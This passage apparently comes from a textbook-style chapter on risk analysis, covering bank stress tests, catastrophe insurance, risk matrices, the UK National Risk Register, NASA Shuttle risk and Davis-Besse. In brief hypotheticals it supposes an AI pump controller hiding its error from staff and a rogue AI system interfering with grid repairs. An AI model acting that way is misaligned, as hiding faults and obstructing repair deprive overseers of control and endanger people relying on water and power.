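According to the Federal Reserve (2026), American banks in the stress tests substantially increased their capital in the years right after the crisis. New international rules also required more capital over that period, so the increase alone does not show how much the tests achieved. Studies that compare tested banks with others give better evidence of the tests' effects. In *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (2018), Acharya, Berger and Roman found that tested banks cut lending, particularly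 to riskier borrowers. In *Stress tests and small business lending* (2020), Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues found that the most affected banks moved credit away from risky places and charged more for small loans. Total credit did not fall, because smaller banks took a larger share of the market.

Both results suggest that the tests made large banks more careful, which was the aim. Some of the risk probably moved to lenders outside the tests, which may be an improvement if those lenders can fail without bringing down others. However, some of the banks' caution was temporary. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) reports that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, and then let them fall back.

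### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates then rose sharply, and the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its balance sheet. That difference was nearly as large as the bank's total capital of about $16 billion.

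On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The reverse stress test above describes the same kind of failure, with slightly different numbers.

SVB had not yet taken the Fed's stress test. Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and SVB's first test would have been in 2024. It might well have passed, because the Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling or staying close to zero, which favors bondholders. The test also focused on losses on loans and investments, but a bank can run out of cash in two days while its capital ratio still looks healthy.

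Silicon Valley Bank's own models had shown some signs of trouble before it failed. According to a review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, the bank failed its internal test of whether it could meet withdrawals in the summer of 2022, and managers then switched to milder assumptions. They also changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which made the risk from rising rates look smaller even though the bank's bonds were the same. A better model would not have helped managers who were willing to adjust it until it produced the result they wanted.

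In 2024 the Fed examined the effects of rising rates and expensive deposits in a separate analysis that did not affect any bank's capital requirement. In the main scenario for 2026, rates fall again. The fall produces $42.6 billion of gains at banks that must count changes in the value of certain bonds in their capital, so the test that sets requirements still leaves out part of the damage from a future rise in rates. First Citizens, which bought most of SVB after SVB failed, had the lowest capital ratio in that test.

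### Should regulators publish their models?

The Fed used to keep most details of its models secret, and a bank's capital requirement could change substantially from year to year. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the Fed proposed in October 2025 to publish the models' equations, variables and coefficients and take public comment on them.

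Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair, argued in the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement that requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, added that outsiders' comments would improve the models. Lewis and his fellow reviewers had made a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study.

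But banks respond to a published model, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate does not change how often it fails. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), still a Fed governor, listed ten objections to the proposals. Among other things, he expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models understate, and to adopt temporary hedges that would be unrealistic in a real crisis. He adds that if banks all rely on the Fed's models, they may neglect their own and crowd into the same investments. Comments could also push requirements steadily downwards, since banks will complain about models that are too harsh but not about those that are too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Mondaq, likewise warned that banks would "know exactly how to game the tests".

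Barr calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of bank revenue to offset most of this increase and overall requirements not to change materially. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model depends on the banks' own estimates.

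The old stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives some support to Barr's view. It was "fully disclosed" (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*), but it still failed. Disclosure did not cause the mild scenario or the missing loans, but it also did not lead anyone to correct them, which weakens the claim that public comment will keep models up to date. The new process could even slow updates, since the Fed must now consult the public before each important change.

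In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Governor Barr (2026) objected to leaving the buffers at outdated levels and said that model changes had made the 2026 test milder. But the Fed's report on the results describes the models as largely unchanged. The economy shrinks by 4.6 per cent in the 2026 scenario, compared with 7.8 per cent in 2025, although shares and commercial property fall further.

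*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September. The Fed will take comments every year and average each bank's last two results. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the reforms to cut yearly changes in requirements by about half.

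Averaging alone would do roughly that. Call three successive results x₁, x₂ and x₃. Without averaging, the latest change in the requirement is x₃ − x₂. With averaging, it is

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

Averaging a bank's stress test results over two years changes its capital requirement by (x₃ − x₁)/2 instead of x₃ − x₂, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the results from three consecutive years. If the results vary independently from year to year, the two differences are typically the same size, so averaging halves the change. This helps when the variation comes from the Fed's choice of scenario, but when a bank has become riskier, averaging also halves the first year's increase in its requirement.

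Barr has proposed a different solution, separating capital levels from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The Fed could then try stranger scenarios without having to justify each one as a rule, but banks would have less reason to care about the results. The results do affect how banks use their money. After every large bank passed in 2026, they reportedly paid out a record amount to shareholders. Barr also predicts that banks will shift their lending towards the loans that the published models treat most leniently, which researchers will be able to check within a few years.

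### Catastrophe models in insurance

An insurer cannot price hurricane cover from a stress test alone, because it needs to know how often hurricanes will occur as well as how much damage they will do. Until the early 1990s, many American insurers relied mainly on past claims. Florida had seen few severe hurricanes for decades, while a great many people had moved to the coast. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion and put more than ten of them out of business. Within hours, the modelling firm AIR had estimated that losses could exceed $13 billion, but many insurers did not believe it.

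Catastrophe models then became standard. Modellers use weather records and physics to simulate many thousands of possible years of storms. For each storm, they estimate the wind at every insured building, the damage that wind would cause, and how much the insurer would owe after deductibles and limits. The result is the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, with a probability for each level of loss. In the small invented example below, at most one serious storm strikes each year.

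| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm on the coast | 1 in 10 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Severe storm in the suburbs | 1 in 50 | $400 million | $8 million |
| Severe storm in the city | 1 in 250 | $3 billion | $12 million |

The insurer must charge at least $25 million a year for these storms, and almost half of that is for the city storm, which it will probably never face. European Union rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which is a value at risk at the 99.5 per cent level. Only the city storm costs more than $400 million, and its chance is below 1 in 200, so $400 million satisfies the rule. If scientists raised their estimate of that chance from 1 in 250 to 1 in 190, the requirement would jump to $3 billion.

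These models are based on more evidence than most estimates of rare catastrophes. Meteorologists have more than a century of hurricane records, engineers can inspect damaged roofs, and each season brings new claims to compare with the forecasts. Estimates of the most extreme losses still depend on extrapolation, and a storm may cause damage in a way the modellers left out.

### Pricing an AI disaster

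Terrorism losses are harder for insurers to estimate because attackers choose their targets and react to defences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. A programme Congress created in 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses this cover, and the government pays a share of very large losses. The Treasury collects data from insurers each year, including estimates of their losses from hypothetical attacks.

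*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 2026) proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Treasury might, for example, describe an attack in which AI agents shut down a regional power grid for ten days in January. Every insurer would then review its policies and report what it would owe for closed factories, burst pipes, spoiled food and lawsuits against hospitals.

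This is a stress test for the insurance industry, and it would be useful even if nobody could say how likely the attack was. Insurers would find out whether several lines of business would lose money at once, and the Treasury could add up their results to see whether the industry could pay. Insurers would still need a probability to set a premium, and claims from ordinary cyberattacks are a poor guide to it. The losses would also be less certain than those from a truck bomb, because engineers know how far a given blast breaks windows, but the length of an AI-caused blackout would depend on what the attackers do next and whether the defenders' own software still works.

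Insurance works best when losses are independent, but shared AI systems could cause many customers to have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 water companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious control failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and rarely more than 20. If all the companies use the same controller and a single fault would disable it everywhere, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer would expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. An insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium in both cases and go bankrupt in the second. An exercise based on a named scenario would quickly reveal this risk if insurers knew which AI systems their customers used, but at present they may not ask.

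The exercise would miss whatever the policies do not cover. Many cyber policies exclude war and the failure of public infrastructure, so a low total might mean only that households and hospitals would bear most of the cost. Deaths appear in the figures only where someone has a policy or a claim against an insured company. In the worst scenarios, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, no insurer could pay for more than a fraction of the harm. The Treasury could partly fix this by asking insurers to estimate the losses they exclude as well as those they would pay. Congress would then know before a disaster how much of the cost the public would bear.

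## Risk registers and risk matrices

A stress test examines one severe event at a time, but a government or large company faces dozens of possible disasters. Many organisations track and compare them in a risk register, a maintained list of risks with scores, owners and planned responses. They usually rank the entries on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other.

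### A register entry for an AI risk

The water company's entry for its AI pump controller might look like the one below. The likelihoods come from the company's fault tree, in which the controller wrongly stops the pumps an average of once every five years.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The AI controller wrongly stops the pumps and the hospital loses its water |
| Cause | The controller mistakes a drop in pressure for a burst main |
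| Owner | Director of operations |
| Existing safeguards | Staff can restart the pumps by hand; the hospital has a reserve tank |
| Likelihood over five years without the safeguards | 63 per cent |
| Likelihood over five years with them | 0.5 per cent |
| Impact | 4 out of 5, because patients could die |
| Planned action | Fit a pressure gauge that does not depend on the controller, by 31 March |
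| Warning sign | More than one wrong shutdown in a year |
| Next review | 1 June, or whenever the software changes |

The company needs to estimate both the likelihood of harm with its safeguards, which is the risk it is running now, and the likelihood without them, which is the risk it would run if the safeguards turned out not to work.

The company has to choose bands before it can place the entry on a matrix. The grid below uses the likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register and multiplies the two scores. Suppose the company rates a score of up to 4 as low, 5 to 12 as medium, and 15 or more as high.

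| Likelihood over five years | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (over 25%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 (5–25%) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 (1–5%) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 (0.2–1%) | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8** | 10 |
| 1 (under 0.2%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The hospital entry scores 2 × 4 = 8, which is medium. If the controller also hid its error from the staff, the risk would be nine times as large, at 4.4 per cent over five years. The score would rise to 12, but the rating would still be medium, so a manager who looked only at the ratings would not notice the change.

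### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that this problem is general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 per cent.

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One machine leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably fall into the highest frequency band, which has no upper limit. A one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times what the second machine loses.

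Cox's most serious result concerns hazards that are rarer the worse they are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a matrix that has only two bands on each axis. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that

frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard low on both axes gets a low rating, and a hazard high on one axis gets a medium rating.

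| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| Severe and rare | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

With these numbers, every low-rated hazard has a risk above 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard has a risk below it. Someone who used the matrix to rank a low-rated hazard against a medium-rated one would always get the order wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get it right half the time. Vatanpour and her co-authors expect the underlying pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to make the worst events rare.

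The researchers then tested the idea on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. The low rating covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but the matrix never rated a real infection above one that posed a larger risk. Such errors occurred only when the researchers added invented hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

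Their choice of bands probably helped. Most steps on either axis represented a factor of ten, so a hazard ten times worse and ten times rarer moved up one band in severity and down one in likelihood. Cox's example has evenly spaced bands, which do not balance in this way.

The calculated risks also depend on the severity scores that assessors choose. Vatanpour and colleagues gave the mildest infections a severity of 10 and the deadliest 100,000, so the calculated risk from the mild TT virus (3) was 30 times that from HIV (0.1). If they had given the deadliest infections a severity of 10 million, HIV would have had the higher risk.

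The same choice can reverse the ranking in an ordinary register, a problem that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel raised in 2014. Suppose the water company has another entry for an AI chatbot that sends customers the wrong bills, with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2. This entry scores 10 and ranks above the hospital entry, which scores 8. If the company numbered its impact bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the chatbot would still score 10 but the hospital would score 16. The original numbers put the bands in order but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so multiplying them gives a result with no fixed meaning.

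### What a register is good for

Supporters of the matrix can reply that it is mainly a way to organise discussion. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists ease of use and quick sorting as strengths. It also warns that different people give quite different scores. Those differences can be useful in a meeting. If one engineer puts the hospital risk in band 2 and another in band 4, the second may know that the tank is often empty.

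A register also assigns responsibility. The findings of the Hurricane Pam and Cygnus exercises needed named owners and deadlines, and a register has a field for each. This benefit does not depend on the scores, so the water company could replace them with an estimated frequency and a range of possible harm, and keep the owner, the safeguards and the deadline.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government has published a National Risk Register since 2008, as the public version of a classified assessment. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The government department responsible for each risk estimates its likelihood and impact, and panels of specialists review the estimates. Touzet and colleagues call the method semi-quantitative because it attaches numbers to judgements that are partly qualitative.

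Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page for the 2023 edition, the likelihood is the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the period. Readers can easily confuse this with the chance of any event of that kind. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes the briefing Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in 2018. It gave the chance of an influenza pandemic as 3 per cent a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two would give the correct average, 22,500 deaths a year, only if every pandemic were as bad as the worst case.

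The matrix is least precise about the rarest events. Its middle three likelihood bands each cover a factor of five, but the lowest is "<0.2%", which would include both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In 2019 the government left out scenarios with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. Even with that limit, the lowest band would cover a 200-fold range of likelihood.

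The top of the impact scale has a similar problem, because a disaster far worse than the threshold for a 5 still scores 5. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes half the population ill is in the same square as a failure of the drinking water supply.

Officials also assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two, because those threats change faster. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The accident has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years and goes in band 4, while the attack has a 4 per cent chance over two years and goes in band 3. The shorter period is sensible for planning against attackers, but it makes an attack look less likely on the grid than an accident with the same annual chance.

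### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The classified assessments before Covid-19 had only two worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic, and an outbreak of some other new disease, which officials assumed would stay small.

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
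| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The lower figures came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The health department's expert committee had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but said it could not give any estimate beyond that. The department used SARS as its only model anyway. Hallett concluded that this implied that planners needed to prepare only for an influenza pandemic. She accepted that influenza was the greatest risk, but thought SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

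The two columns were not comparable, because the influenza scenario left out any measures the government might take, while the 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that contact tracing would control the outbreak. This is like comparing the water company's 63 per cent for one risk with its 0.5 per cent for another. Part of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200 came from an assumption about the response, and Britain had not built a contact-tracing system that could cope with a pandemic.

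Because the influenza scenario assumed mass illness, planners concentrated on coping with it and gave little thought to preventing it. In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to plan for handling emergencies, but were inconsistent in using it to decide how to prevent them. He raised the point twice more in 2014, with the Cabinet Office.

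The register also gave false assurance about the plans. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked to see this plan, a check that could have exposed the problem years earlier, it received only interim plans from two public health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

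Officials had also assessed emergencies mostly one at a time, so nobody had examined in advance what a lockdown would do to the economy, schools or people who were already vulnerable. British GDP fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that her team did not have the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. The team aimed to build capabilities that the government could adapt quickly. These are fair reasons not to write dozens of scenarios, but one more, about a new coronavirus spreading as widely as influenza, would have raised the question of mass testing and contact tracing.

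Because likelihood is often hard to estimate, the inquiry also wants officials to give it less weight, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021. This is good advice for the rarest events, but ignoring likelihood altogether would leave ministers with no way to choose between many possible catastrophes. The main mistake, however, was leaving the scenario that mattered off the list, which meant it was never assigned a probability.

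### What the government changed

The government replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario in 2022. The 2026 register covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen, with a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Departments have guidance on vulnerable people, and a dedicated team has red-teamed the government's assessment of its 23 emergency response capabilities.

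The UK government has been slow to adopt several scenarios for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended the change in September 2021, and the inquiry did so again in July 2024. A year later, the UK Government (2025) promised to begin reviewing its method in late 2025, and said it was developing a pilot with the Academy that would consider a broader range of scenarios. The review was still under way in July 2026, with changes due from 2027, and the 2026 register sets out only one reasonable worst case for each risk.

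Ministers also avoided the recommendation Hallett considered most important, to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. They accepted the need for independent advice, and the Cabinet Office tested a system of independent review in December 2025. A statutory body would be harder for a later government to abolish or ignore.

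It is hard to tell from the inquiry how often registers change spending. In 2018–19, Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its risk register that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about it, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources. In Wales, the scores in the government's register suggested that the government had become better at coping with a pandemic. Its most senior official later admitted that the entries were too general and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

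Both cases came to light because a disaster followed, so they cannot show how often a register prompts a useful repair that nobody hears about. Researchers could look for that effect where a rating triggers action. For example, if a department must fund a response to every risk that scores 15 but not to those that score 12, researchers could compare spending and later losses for the two groups.

### How AI appears in the registers

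AI first appeared in the UK's National Risk Register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The guide to the 2026 edition classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Only acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, get an impact score from 1 to 5. The government examines 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*. Departments must also explain how chronic risks could make acute ones worse. AI, for example, can make cyberattacks faster and allow less skilled people to launch them.

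In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office and did not promise to add any. He said the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios, but he gave no likelihood, impact or planned response for them.

The chronic label suits gradual effects, such as the loss of jobs or of trust in public institutions. It does not suit an AI system shutting down the power grid, which would be a sudden event by the guide's own definition. The government could partly answer this by saying that it prepares for consequences common to many risks, such as a national blackout. Generators and water tankers would help whatever the cause. But engineers who repair a grid after a storm can assume that the storm has passed,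 whereas a rogue AI system might still be interfering with their work. Planning only for the consequences would also repeat the mistake made over influenza, because nobody would have to consider how to prevent the event.

Officials may hesitate to add an AI worst case to a risk register because they would have to choose a likelihood band, and specialists disagree widely about the right one. They could instead write several scenarios of different severity, name a department to lead on each, and state that the likelihood is unknown. The departments responsible for power, water and hospitals would then have specific scenarios to plan for.

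### The MIT AI Risk Repository

People writing such an entry can look for ideas in the AI Risk Repository, a public database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers collected risks from published classifications and sorted them by cause and by subject. Sorting by cause means asking whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The subjects include misinformation, malicious use and failures of the AI system itself. The water company could check its register against these subjects to see whether it had missed any.

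The repository catalogues risks but does not estimate how likely or how harmful they are. If it had 60 entries on biased decisions and three on loss of control, that would mean only that the published classifications mention bias more often. The entries also overlap. One classification might list "privacy" and another "leaks of personal data", so a company that gave each entry a probability and added them up would count some events twice.

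The catalogue helps answer the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, what can go wrong, but it often gives only a heading where an analyst needs a sequence of events. "AI system failure" could mean a wrong bill or a hospital without water. The company still has to work out the steps, estimate how often they would occur, and decide who will install the pressure gauge.

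## How organisations use and ignore risk analysis

A water company's analysts can show that an independent pressure gauge would protect a hospital, but someone still has to pay for the gauge and stop the pumps while engineers fit it. Managers may disbelieve a sound analysis, reinterpret it, or file it without acting on it. Even a weak analysis can do some good if the people preparing it find and fix a fault in the system.

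### Production pressure and drift at NASA

In the early 1980s NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew. Afterwards, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

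NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost the Shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. If the engineers' estimate had been right, it would have been 39 per cent.

The managers had evidence against their estimate at the time. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

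Schedules and past successes gradually loosened the standards too. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, where the crack means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

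NASA similarly loosened its rule for turbine blades in the main engines. At first it wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as it would allow in service. It later applied the rule to separate parts, and then limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. Finally, some officials argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke.

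In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that people at NASA came to accept each departure from the Shuttle's design as normal because they had accepted a similar one before. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the usual explanation of the Challenger accident, that managers under pressure had knowingly overruled their engineers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the Shuttle kept coming back.

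The two explanations call for different remedies. Punishment might deter a manager who gambles knowingly, but one who believes the evidence is reassuring needs a limit set in advance and an outsider to enforce it. Simple arithmetic would also have helped. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and the 24 earlier successes ruled out only loss rates above about 12 per cent, so they gave no reason to doubt the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

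In 2003 NASA lost the Shuttle Columbia after insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. Foam had come off on most missions, and managers had come to believe that it could not seriously harm the Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's idea to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it is weaker support for her idea than an independent analysis would be. The recurrence of the pattern at NASA after 17 years is better evidence, but neither accident shows how often organisations accept a deviation that really is harmless.

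### What a better estimate could have done

NASA later used lessons from the whole programme to recalculate the risk of its early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces an estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On these figures, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 7 per cent, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated risk is somewhat too high.

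Redesigning the Shuttle after the Challenger accident cut the risk by about 40 per cent. The risk later rose by about 80 per cent when NASA, for environmental reasons, stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which unexpectedly led to more debris hitting the Shuttle. This undid much of the improvement, so experience did not automatically make flying safer.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That would have been far too low, but still 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. An analysis that understates the risk can therefore still justify grounding a fleet.

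Risk analysis would have helped the Space Shuttle program only if managers had believed it. One early analysis had put the risk at 1 in 35, and another between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so managers who disliked the higher estimate could turn to the lower one. Johnson (2012) reports in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* that risk analysis eventually reached the meetings where managers made decisions, and that funding for NASA's safety staff swung with accidents and periods of success. A long run of successes is a bad time to cut that funding, because people are also most likely to relax their standards then.

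### Davis-Besse and the seven-week delay

In 2001, cracks were found in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

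The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the risk estimate behind that decision. NRC staff put the chance of a nozzle failure at 1 in 50 per year and the chance that it would lead to core damage at 1 in 370:

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year

The NRC calculated a probability of about 1 in 200,000 for the extra seven weeks, although scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. Even the NRC's lower figure was ten times the 1 in 2 million that its guidance suggested as a limit for temporarily relaxing a plant's rules. The yearly figure was more than five times the increase at which the NRC would normally refuse a permanent change.

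The estimate was also too low, because staff had considered cracks but not corrosion. When the plant shut down, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the water, and it had begun to bulge. French plants had already dealt with this kind of corrosion. The NRC had recognised the danger in an internal memo in 1994, seven years before the decision, but treated it as a long-term problem because some analyses suggested that serious damage would take at least six to nine years.

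NRC officials treated the estimate in incompatible ways. One thought the data were too poor to support a probability and wanted the plant shut down. Others accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, and another ignored the estimate but also supported the delay. The agency had no rule for how much weight a risk estimate should carry in a shutdown decision.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected this in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The staff did not know about the corrosion. GAO found no records that could settle the question of motive, partly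 because the NRC did not explain its decision in writing for a year.

Meserve is right that the hole does not by itself prove the decision unreasonable. But the NRC's own estimate exceeded its limits before anyone found the hole, and officials needed a much stronger written justification for overriding those limits. They also accepted safeguards they had not checked. FirstEnergy had offered to assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and the NRC learned only later that the operator would also have other duties.

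Production pressure had affected the plant for longer than those seven weeks. FirstEnergy's restart schedule had limited how much boric acid workers could clean off the lid. The NRC considered the company a good performer, so it inspected the company less. That policy saves inspectors' time but makes a mistaken good rating harder to discover.

### Plans that reassure and paperwork that replaces safety

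Some analyses and plans have little effect because their main use is to reassure people. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His cases included plans to clean up a huge oil spill in Alaska, evacuate the area around a nuclear plant on Long Island, and protect Americans in a nuclear war. The planners had almost no experience of these events, so they relied on comparisons with more familiar ones. Their plans persuaded others that somebody was in control.

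When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the barge that should have carried the clean-up equipment was out of service. A drill could have exposed this. In a more extreme case, the Covid-19 Inquiry could not establish that Britain's national plan for SARS had ever existed.

An unrealistic plan can still be honest and useful. Louisiana's officials used parts of the unfinished Hurricane Pam plans during Katrina. Clarke chose cases in which the gap between plan and reality was unusually wide, so they do not show what share of disaster plans are fantasies. A practical way to test whether a plan is realistic is to pick the most demanding commitment in it, such as reaching a spill within a few hours, and make the organisation try it without notice.

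Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) distinguishes "safety work", which is what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, forms and training, from the "safety of work", which is how well the organisation protects people from harm. Safety work can reassure staff, satisfy outsiders or keep procedures running without changing anything physical.

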